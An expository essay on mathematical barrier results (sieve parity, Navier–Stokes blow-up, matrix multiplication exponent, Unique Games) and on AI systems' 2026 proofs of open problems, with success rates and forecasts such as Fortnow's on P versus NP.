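Up to a million, the list of numbers with an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, has 499,735 members, and the odd list has 500,265. The split gets proportionally closer to equal as the range grows. The multiples of 3 up to N also split almost equally, because they are the numbers up to N/3 multiplied by 3. Those numbers split almost equally, and multiplying by 3 adds one prime factor, which moves each number to the other list. The multiples of any other d also split almost equally. A sieve therefore can't distinguish the two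 lists. If it could prove that the odd list contains primes, the same argument would prove that the even list does, which is false.

The twin prime conjecture is a direct example of this problem. Chen Jingrun proved in 1973 that for infinitely many primes p, the number p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes. A sieve alone cannot rule out that p + 2 is a product of two primes for all but finitely many of these p.

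John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec overcame the parity problem in 1998, when they proved that there are infinitely many primes of the form a² + b⁴, such as 17 = 1² + 2⁴ and 41 = 5² + 2⁴. Only about one number in a thousand below a trillion has this form. Friedlander and Iwaniec gave the sieve extra information about how the numbers on the list factor. They wrote these numbers as products m × n, gave each product a plus or minus sign according to whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors, and showed that the signs almost cancel, even when each m has its own weight. The signs need not cancel on Selberg's even list, because n there has an even number of prime factors exactly when m does, so the weights can match the signs. Their proof of the cancellation used the factorisation of a² + b⁴ into the complex numbers a + b²i and a − b²i.

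Nobody knows how to get comparable information about twin primes, and the twin prime conjecture appears to still be open. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and by 2014 James Maynard and the Polymath collaboration had reduced the bound to 246. A strong unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed would reduce it to 6, but the parity problem prevents this method from reaching 2.

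The year's AI results about primes have not helped much. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis gives precise information about primes in each arithmetic progression, but sieve arguments mostly need this information only on average, which the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already provided in 1965. OpenAI's proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros even closed a possible route. Roger Heath-Brown showed in 1983 that such zeros close enough to 1 would imply that there are infinitely many twin primes. The function χ(n), which depends only on the remainder when n is divided by q, would then nearly always show whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors, and a sieve could use that information.

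### Tao's averaged equation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes over time. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, called blow-up.

Most attempts to prove smoothness relied on the fact that, if no outside force acts, the fluid's kinetic energy can only fall, as viscosity turns it into heat. But this limit on energy doesn't stop a flow from concentrating in ever smaller and faster swirls. From any solution of the equations, we can make another that is a tenth of the size and ten times as fast. Its volume is a thousandth of the original and its squared speed is a hundred times greater, so it has only a tenth of the energy.

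Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, turned this difficulty into a barrier. Tao replaced the equation's nonlinear term, which describes how the fluid carries itself along, with an average of rotated, rescaled and filtered versions of itself. The new equation obeys the same energy law, and its altered term satisfies essentially all the upper bounds proved for the original. Yet some of its initially smooth solutions blow up in finite time. A proof of smoothness that used only the energy law and those upper bounds would also apply to the averaged equation, where its conclusion is false. Earlier examples of this kind either lacked the energy law or worked only in five or more dimensions.

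The barrier did not rule out proofs that use finer details of the true equations, such as how the flow carries and stretches vortices. But Tao also noticed that the construction suggested a way to make solutions of the true equations blow up, and he was "increasingly inclined to believe" that this happens for a very small set of starting conditions.

### Blow-up with and without a force

By September 2026, according to Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, experts widely expected blow-up to be possible with a smooth outside force, and even without one. The most promising strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa:

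1. Start with a smooth flow that solves the equations with some smooth force.
2. Add a small, rapidly varying wave shortly before the intended time of blow-up. The existing flow amplifies the wave exponentially, and the wave barely affects the flow in return, as Tao (2026) explained in a separate post.
3. Adjust the force slightly, so that the flow and the wave together solve the equations exactly.
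4. Repeat with ever finer waves. In the limit the velocity blows up, but the adjustments to the force shrink so quickly that the total force stays smooth.

Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with much help from AI, used a variant of this method on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

On 8 September OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. It describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, develops a vortex that spirals inward as it stretches out. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays smooth. OpenAI had asked some groups of agents to prove smoothness and others to prove blow-up. It moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes after about 100 agents found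 a blow-up for the unforced Euler equations.

This settled the Millennium problem as officially stated but left open the better-known question of whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*). Alpöge and Buckmaster answered that question in November. They used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao calls this approach one of the expected paths to the result.

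So Tao's barrier correctly suggested that the statement the standard estimates couldn't prove was false. But a barrier alone is poor evidence that a statement is false. For example, the parity problem blocks sieve proofs of the twin prime conjecture, which nearly all number theorists believe. Tao's example was more informative because the averaged equation closely resembles the true one and blows up by a mechanism that might also occur in the true one. Selberg's even list, by contrast, has no primes because Selberg chose it that way, so it gives no reason to doubt that there are infinitely many twin primes.

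### The limits of the laser method

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Since the entries can themselves be matrices, one can apply the method repeatedly. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this reduces the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million. In general, Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries.

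From the late 1980s, nearly all the progress came from Strassen's laser method. The method starts with a calculation other than matrix multiplication that is known to take few operations, combines many copies of it, and sets some of the variables to zero so that only separate matrix products remain. The number of operations in the original calculation then gives an upper bound on the number needed for the matrix products. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found a particularly good starting calculation, which gave ω < 2.376 in 1990. Over the next 36 years, researchers reduced this bound only to 2.371177.

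*Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) showed why upper bounds on ω were improving so slowly. Combining more copies of the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation could never prove that ω is below 2.3725, and even broad generalisations of this method could not get below about 2.3078, according to the online problem list *Matrix Multiplication*. In 2022, Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got just below 2.3725 by treating the variables asymmetrically, in a way the first limit did not cover.

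*Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (2018) proved a limit on a much larger class of methods, which can transform the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation in almost any way. *Barriers for fast matrix multiplication from irreversibility* (2018) proved a limit that applies to many other starting calculations. If converting a calculation into independent multiplications and back loses efficiency, no method that starts from that calculation can show that ω = 2.

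OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This compares with the published limits as follows:

| Methods | Cannot prove ω below | Is 9/4 lower? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser method on copies of the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation | 2.3725 | yes |
| Broad generalisations of this | about 2.3078 | yes |
| Universal method on any Coppersmith–Winograd calculation | 2.16805 | no |

### How polynomials gave 9/4

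OpenAI avoided these limits by starting from a different calculation, the multiplication of polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit version. Suppose that we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_(c+1), but can afford only c multiplications:

1. Multiply A by each of the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable.
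2. Multiply the second result by z, the third by z² and so on, and add them all up. Everything cancels except AP₁ − z^c × AP_(c+1).
3. If c is large enough, these two terms involve different powers of z, so we can read off AP₁. The differences then give AP₂, AP₃ and the rest in turn.
4. Some powers of z between the two terms are unused. This leaves room for some of the coefficients of one more product, AQ, so c multiplications give c + 2 results.

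If each polynomial has L coefficients and c = 3L, the differences have L + 1 coefficients, so the inputs get longer by a factor of 1 + 3/c, while the number of results grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c. By repeating the trick in many variables and swapping the roles of inputs and outputs, Pass turns it into a method for multiplying matrices. The method's exponent is close to 3/2 × log(1 + 3/c) / log(1 + 2/c). For large c the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The method is useless in practice because its constant factors are enormous.

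Most of the tools in OpenAI's own proof date from the 1980s. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) identify one main new ingredient, a rule for adding up the contributions of several calculations that share an input. They apply this rule to a calculation that Strassen published in 1987 and get ω < 2.32112, already better than any previous bound from the Coppersmith–Winograd calculation. The lack of this one inequality seems to have held the field back for decades.

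The polynomial method soon had its own barrier. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that OpenAI's rules for transforming and combining polynomial products cannot give an exponent below 9/4.

### Why the lower bound was a surprise

On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can give an exponent below 9/4, so ω = 9/4. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that, for every n ≥ 2, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even when additions are not counted.

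Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n². OpenAI's explicit bound, n^(9/4)/2, is larger than Bläser's only when n is above 625. Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson showed in 2018 that rank arguments, which Anthropic used for one case of its VP ≠ VNP proof, could never give a bound above 8n². OpenAI's bound exceeds 8n² once n is above 65,536, so its proof must use more than rank arguments.

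Many experts had also expected a different answer. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω = 2, although there was no strong argument for it. In October, William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, had thought that either someone would find an algorithm that improved on 9/4, or 9/4 would go unimproved for so long that people began to believe it was optimal. It had never occurred to him that someone might prove it optimal.

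Maier outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would make these networks smaller than a separate theorem allows. The result applies only to algebraic circuits, and Gasarch notes that nobody has proved a similar bound for ordinary circuits.

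### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a list of conditions on pairs of variables, where each variable can take k values. In every condition, the value of either variable determines the value of the other. An example with k = 7 is "x − y leaves remainder 3 on division by 7". If all the conditions can hold together, we can easily satisfy them by guessing the value of one variable, following the conditions to the others, and trying another guess if we reach a contradiction. If only 99% can hold together, this method fails, because a single bad condition can spoil every value deduced from it.

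Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even rough approximation is hard. Under his conjecture, for all positive ε and δ, however small, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the conditions from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ.

If P ≠ NP, the conjecture determines how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems. In Max-Cut, for example, the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast algorithm in the 1990s that achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If Khot's conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

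Several results had restricted what a proof could look like:

- Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm in 2010 that solves games with N variables in about 2^(N^a) steps, where a approaches 0 as ε does. If a proof translated logical formulas into games of only modestly greater size, whatever the value of ε, this algorithm would solve SAT far faster than anyone thinks possible. The games must therefore become much larger than the formulas as ε shrinks. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis hardly weakens this argument, because the new 3-SAT algorithms are only barely faster than exponential.
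- Ran Raz ruled out a natural plan in 2008. The plan was to start with games in which the two cases differ only slightly, as in Max-Cut, and to widen the gap by playing many copies at once. Raz showed that for some games the gap widens too slowly.
- In 2012 Barak and colleagues showed that a stronger algorithm, called sum of squares, quickly solves the games that had defeated weaker algorithms. This left researchers without good candidates for hard games, and some doubted the conjecture.

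Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof in 2018 of a weaker version, with 1/2 in place of 1 − ε.

OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof of the full conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. Aaronson published the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. Proofs in this area usually encode each variable's value as a long table of bits and use a noise test, which looks up the entries at two slightly different positions and checks that they agree. The standard encoding, the long code, represents the value i by listing the i-th bit of every string of k bits, so it needs 2^k entries. Researchers had also developed a more compact "short code". Moshkovitz found that OpenAI's proof instead uses "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She still suspected that a proof might exist using a more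 natural code based on half-spaces. OpenAI's paper also proves the best possible hardness results for Max-Cut and similar problems without relying on the conjecture.

### New ideas or old ones?

Each of these proofs is consistent with the barriers because it either uses methods that the relevant barrier doesn't cover or proves something that the barrier doesn't forbid. The Navier–Stokes proofs do the second, since they prove blow-up and Tao's barrier concerned only proofs of smoothness. The proof for the unforced equations followed a strategy that experts already had in mind, and the hard part was carrying it out.

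The proof of the upper bound for matrix multiplication went beyond the methods that the earlier limits covered, mainly by recombining old ideas. Once the new rule was known, other researchers quickly found simpler proofs. Doğan and colleagues mention one that uses mostly classical tools, by Yuval Filmus, who had helped prove the 2014 limits.

The lower bound is harder to classify. Its proof goes beyond rank arguments, but the paper is 111 pages long and depends on other new manuscripts. The proof uses compression in a way similar to the VP ≠ VNP proofs, but it isn't yet clear whether the arguments have anything deeper in common.

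Gasarch observes that we would really like to prove that *known* techniques cannot solve a problem. A barrier theorem covers only techniques that someone has defined precisely, and for matrix multiplication the definitions left out combinations of ideas available since the 1980s. Barriers are therefore weak evidence that a problem needs a radically new idea. Fortnow wrote in November that P versus NP does need new techniques, which AI "won't come up with on its own". If the code in the Unique Games proof is as new as Moshkovitz thought, it is the best evidence against his claim about AI.

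That proof also has the least clear relation to earlier barriers. Moshkovitz complained that the paper relies on previous work without discussing why it can be used "despite impossibility results". Because the proof is correct, the new construction must fall outside the assumptions of those results. Nobody had explained how it does so when Aaronson published these reactions the day after the release.

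## What AI systems have and have not settled

In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. To learn about limits from this record, we also need to know how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve. The companies that run the systems have published much less about these failures.

### From May to November

The first famous result of the year concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that, for every ε > 0, the number is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May an internal OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to refute this for an ε of about 10⁻³⁸. According to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Lijie Chen simply gave the model the problem, and it produced a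 correct argument of several pages. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised ε to about 0.014. The best upper bound is still n^(4/3), so nobody knows the true growth rate.

A few days later Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine more of Erdős's problems, with proofs in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main online list between January 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier.

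In August OpenAI released ten results on problems whose main question had gone without progress for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes, among others, a non-sofic group (one that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense) and a proof of Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest volume of certain convex bodies. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

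Three of the ten results improved a known bound without finding the exact answer. One was a lower bound on circuits for the permanent, slightly above n². Readers of Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* objected that the proof used methods from the 1980s and that the bound was weaker than known bounds for other polynomials. Aaronson replied that this made it even stranger that the bound for such a famous problem had not improved beyond n² for decades. If the readers were right about the methods, a problem can stay open for a long time even when a standard technique would advance it.

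OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. Proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and a 2009 conjecture about quantum computing came in November. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the 2009 conjecture rules out a class of quantum speedups. To answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, a quantum computer cannot use vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs.

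### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 Anthropic published an unsuccessful attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, cited this attempt along with that summer's successes and judged that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

The October release contained a 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called this an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

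The difference matters for counting primes. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below x. If we ignore smaller factors, the October result limits the formula's error to x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would limit it to √x. For x = 10²⁴, these limits are 10²¹ and 10¹².

At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one could no longer be sure of such things. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge had a proof from Anthropic's models, less than four months after Claude's unsuccessful attempt.

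### The October success rate

The October release is the only one of these for which we have a count of the problems tried. OpenAI published statistics on its attempts in an online repository, and the counts and percentages that Leech and colleagues report give these approximate figures:

| | Problems | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 4,000 | 100% |
| Some result released | 372 | 9.3% |
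| Fully solved | 234 | 5.9% |
| Only special cases solved | 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof released | 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Even $11,000 is small compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

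The success rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company's models had presumably not got worse, so the later problems were probably harder. But famous problems do not seem to have been harder than others. The release included apparent proofs for 90 problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, that is a success rate of 18%, about twice the overall rate. Perhaps famous problems come with more partial results for a model to build on.

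We also can't tell from the rate how many attempts each problem received. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But OpenAI obtained the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by a different procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that this took far more than three hours of computing. The same procedure might also have solved problems that the model failed to solve in three hours.

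Some of the released results were wrong. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs. These corrections barely change the success rate. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of no retracted AI result that had a Lean proof.

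Other laboratories may have tried many of the same problems without publishing their failures. If we counted every attempt by every model, the success rate would probably be lower, but the share of problems that at least one model could solve might be higher.

### Trials with a fixed list of problems

A better way to measure success is to choose the problems before the trial. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems that they had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI believed at least five of its proofs were correct.

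First Proof is unusually informative about failure because the mathematicians already had proofs of its problems. This means that none of the problems was independent of the axioms they used or required a proof too long to write, so any failure by the model must have come from too little ability or too little effort.

The most systematic trial of AI on truly open problems is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, based on interest and difficulty. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem and required a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

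This is lower than the rate for full solutions in October, although $300 is within the range of what an October result cost. The Lean requirement may be one reason. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, whose original proof took 18 pages while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A model that found the 18-page proof could have run out of money before finishing the Lean version. In October OpenAI released papers whether or not a Lean proof was ready. It also used an internal model and had no reason to restrict itself to difficult problems.

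Epoch AI has another collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which a program can check any proposed answer. Most of the problems require finding an object, such as a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Epoch AI's program can confirm a correct table in moments. But if none exists, every submission will fail, and no one could tell from the failures whether the table is impossible or merely hard to find.

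FrontierMath Erdős has a similar blind spot for any problem that is independent of Lean's theory, because it accepts only proofs and disproofs.

### What kinds of problems AI settled

If AI systems could settle only statements of a certain logical form, that might indicate a limit. The table below sorts fourteen results by the form of the statement proved. In an existence statement, some object has a property; in a universal statement, every object of some kind has it; and mixed statements combine the two. Constants don't affect the sorting, so "some constant works in every case" counts as universal. A proof that a problem is NP-hard counts as a construction, because it involves building a translation from SAT.

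| Result | Month | Form | Type of proof | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture false | May | mixed | construction | discrete geometry |
| Non-sofic groups exist | August | mixed | both | group theory |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture false | August | existence | construction | operator algebras |
| Quantum parallel repetition | August | universal | impossibility | quantum complexity |
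| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | August | universal | impossibility | convex geometry |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | September | existence | construction | fluid equations |
| Unique Games Conjecture | October | mixed | construction | complexity theory |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | October | mixed | impossibility | number theory |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | October | mixed | construction | algorithms |
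| No Landau–Siegel zeros | October | universal | impossibility | number theory |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | November | universal | impossibility | quantum complexity |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | November | universal | impossibility | number theory |
| VP ≠ VNP | November | mixed | impossibility | algebraic complexity |
| ω = 9/4 | November | mixed | both | algorithms |

A computer could not confirm any of these statements just by finding one finite object. This is true even of the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, because the conjecture allows exceptions for small n, so refuting it requires infinitely many, ever larger sets of points. With an ε of 10⁻³⁸, n^(1+ε) does not reach twice n until n has about 3 × 10³⁷ digits, so no search through actual sets of points could have found the pattern. By contrast, a computer can directly check a counterexample to the Jacobian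 conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. Alpöge refuted that conjecture with Anthropic's model Claude Fable before the August release.

One entry is a theorem about limits. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists. OpenAI's model proved that none exists for solutions in fractions either. The argument that links halting to incompleteness then shows that, if ZFC is sound, some equation has no solution in fractions but ZFC cannot prove that it has none.

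The results also cover many fields. In May, some readers of Aaronson's blog pointed out that the successes were short proofs in areas like combinatorics, and doubted that AI could contribute to fields that depend on long chains of theory. By October, the 62-page proof for Hilbert's tenth problem relied on two other new papers from the same release. One of them concerned the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which belongs to one of the most theory-heavy parts of number theory.

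However, these fourteen are famous successes, and a fair test would compare success rates. We would need to sort all 4,000 problems, including the failures, by form and field. For example, if nine-tenths of the problems OpenAI tried were universal statements, we would expect most of the successes to be universal statements even if that form were no easier than others.

### Problems that AI missed and later solved

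When one AI system fails to prove a statement and another later proves it, the first failure was not due to independence or to an impossibly long proof. This happened several times in 2026.

The shortest gap between one AI system failing on a problem and another solving it was about a month. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that when two players who share entangled quantum particles play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls towards zero as the number of copies grows. He could not show that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on such theorems. About a month before the August release, he tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress, according to remarks reprinted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.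 OpenAI's internal model then proved the exponential version, starting from where Yuen's paper left off.

Anthropic took from August to November to settle the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's lower bound for the permanent was barely above n² in August and above every fixed power of n in November. One critic of the August bound had argued that its method could hardly lead to VP ≠ VNP, because it worked equally well for some polynomials that are easy to compute. That may well be right about the method, but the November proofs used other methods, so the criticism did not show how long the problem would stay open. OpenAI found an upper bound for matrix multiplication in October and the matching lower bound seven weeks later.

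In these cases both the model and the amount of computing may have changed, so we can't tell which made the difference. An experiment by Alpöge separates them better. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Fable, which was already publicly available, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five of them within a day. For those five, the main obstacle before August seems to have been that nobody had tried a good enough model with enough computing. Alpöge did have the advantage of knowing that some AI system could solve these problems.

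### Why the remaining problems are unsolved

Nobody has publicly traced any of these failures to independence or to proof length. That would require proving that the statement is independent of a named theory or that its shortest proof is enormous, and both are hard to prove.

Too little effort is a simpler explanation for many of the failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". He added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could use far more computing. Within four months, AI systems had settled two Millennium problems. The same model with the same budget can also succeed on one run and fail on the next. After its model refuted the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI measured how often its models refuted it with different amounts of computing.

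But we can't conclude that effort explains all the failures, because we only learn the reason for a failure when somebody later solves the problem. Suppose that 40 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, or 1%, are independent of ZFC. After the October release, 3,628 problems had no result, and the 40 would be 1.1% of those, so the release would have barely changed the chance that an unsolved problem is independent. If later models settled all but 400 of the problems, the 40 would be 10% of what remained. Continued failure becomes good evidence of independence only when nearly all the other problems have been settled, and even then a problem might just be very hard.

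In a passage that Willison quoted in September, Terence Tao warned that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them, and that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. The problems left after each round are, on average, the harder ones, so success rates could later fall even if the models keep improving and no limit of logic is involved.

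## What the limits imply for forecasts of AI research ability

To forecast whether AI will settle an open question by a given date, we can multiply three probabilities: that the accepted axioms prove or refute the statement, that some proof is short enough to write, and that a system finds one in time. Suppose a forecaster gives a question a 2% chance of being independent of ZFC and, if it isn't, a 1% chance of having only impossibly long proofs. Even a perfect solver would then have at most about a 97% chance of proving or refuting it. The chance of settling the question could be slightly higher, because a proof of independence would also settle it. For most questions, nearly all the uncertainty is about whether a system will find a proof in time, and theorems about independence and proof length don't help us estimate that.

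### What we can learn from a failed attempt

The probability that a question is independent of ZFC should rise when a strong solver tries the question and fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 questions (2%) are independent and that a solver settles half of the other 980. It fails on 510 questions, which are the 20 independent ones and 490 others. If all we know about a question is that this solver failed on it, the probability that it is independent is 20 in 510, or about 3.9%. If the solver instead settles 90% of the 980, it fails on only 98 of them, and the probability rises to 20 in 118, or about 17%.

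| Share of the other questions that the solver settles | Probability of independence after one failure |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |

As solvers improve, a failure becomes stronger evidence that a question is independent, because a better solver answers more of the ordinary questions but still fails on all the independent ones. The 6% in the first row is roughly the rate of full solutions in OpenAI's October release. The same arithmetic applies to questions whose shortest proofs are too long to write, since a solver fails on those too.

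Repeated failures by the same model are weaker evidence than independent failures would be, because a model that fails for lack of some idea will probably lack it the next time as well. If a model had an independent 50% chance of settling an ordinary question on each attempt, ten failures in a row would raise the probability from 2% to about 95%. In the extreme case, where the model settles half of the ordinary questions on its first attempt and never settles the others, ten failures would raise it only to 3.9%. Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so their failures are correlated too. Human experts' failures are also correlated. Number theorists all missed the short proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, perhaps because its ideas came from another field.

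The calculation also needs a success rate from similar questions. OpenAI's estimate of at least 50% on the First Proof challenge, for example, was for problems that people had already solved. The rate on unsolved problems is likely to be lower, and using 50% for them would make each failure look more significant than it is.

### Fortnow's forecast

Forecasts about P versus NP have relied more on barriers than on independence. On 10 June 2026, in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Lance Fortnow predicted that neither people nor machines would settle the question in his lifetime. Among his reasons, he wrote that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress, and that there was a huge gap between Erdős's combinatorial conjectures and the Millennium problems. He also thought complexity theory was too messy for Lean. He could not get an AI model to write a complete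 Lean proof even of the fact that P is closed under complement, which means only that swapping "yes" and "no" in a fast algorithm's answers gives another fast algorithm.

His other reasons concerned the problem itself. A proof that P ≠ NP has to exclude every fast algorithm, including those that do nothing resembling a search. Fortnow's example, which he got from William Gasarch, is an algorithm meant to find cliques, groups of people in a network who all know each other. It calculates a list of numbers (eigenvalues) from the table of who knows whom. If two of these numbers, at prime positions in the list, differ by more than 1/k, it reports a clique of k people. This algorithm does not work, but a proof has to exclude it too. The only general way we know to handle all fast algorithms is to simulate them, and simulation runs into the relativization barrier.

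Fortnow suggested that anyone tempted to work on P versus NP should first try one of two problems that ought to be "galactically simpler", and predicted that they would fail at those too. One is to show that every problem in BPP, the class of problems that fast algorithms can solve with coin tosses, can also be solved without them in less than exponential time. The other is to show that no algorithm solves SAT in quadratic time, or about n² steps for an input of length n.

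The forecast covers decades, so six months cannot refute it, but we can check how its reasons have held up:

| Fortnow in June | Early December |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of AI failures for each proof | About 16 problems not fully solved for each one that was, in OpenAI's October release |
| A chasm between Erdős's problems and the Millennium problems | AI-assisted proofs had settled two Millennium problems |
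| Complexity theory is too messy for Lean | Lean proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP |
| Simulation is the only general way to handle fast algorithms | Still true, according to Fortnow |
| BPP in less than exponential time is out of reach | Apparently still open, though L = BPL removes coin tosses from algorithms with very little memory |
| "SAT has no quadratic algorithm" is out of reach | Apparently still open; the new circuit bound for 3-SAT is only about 2.43 gates per input bit |

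Fortnow's reasons about the problem itself have held up, but most of his reasons about AI have failed. On 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he wrote that his beliefs had not wavered, though he would be happy to be wrong. It would be reasonable for him to have become somewhat less confident, since part of his original case has failed.

The two easier problems are useful as early warnings, but a proof of P ≠ NP might come without warning. In November, lower bounds for the permanent exceeded every fixed power of n after only modest earlier improvements. A proof of P ≠ NP would also show that SAT has no quadratic algorithm, so both problems could be settled on the same day. One reader replied to Fortnow in June that the shortest proof might combine ideas from three or four distant areas of mathematics, and that perhaps no human is an expert in all of them. An AI system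 would have an advantage in finding such a proof, as one did with Landau–Siegel zeros.

Gasarch had not foreseen a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent 9/4 is optimal, and he became more cautious about such forecasts. In late November he wrote that the "good money" was on a similar lower bound for ordinary circuits being true but remaining unproved for a long time, but he advised waiting 35 days.

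### Aaronson's forecasts

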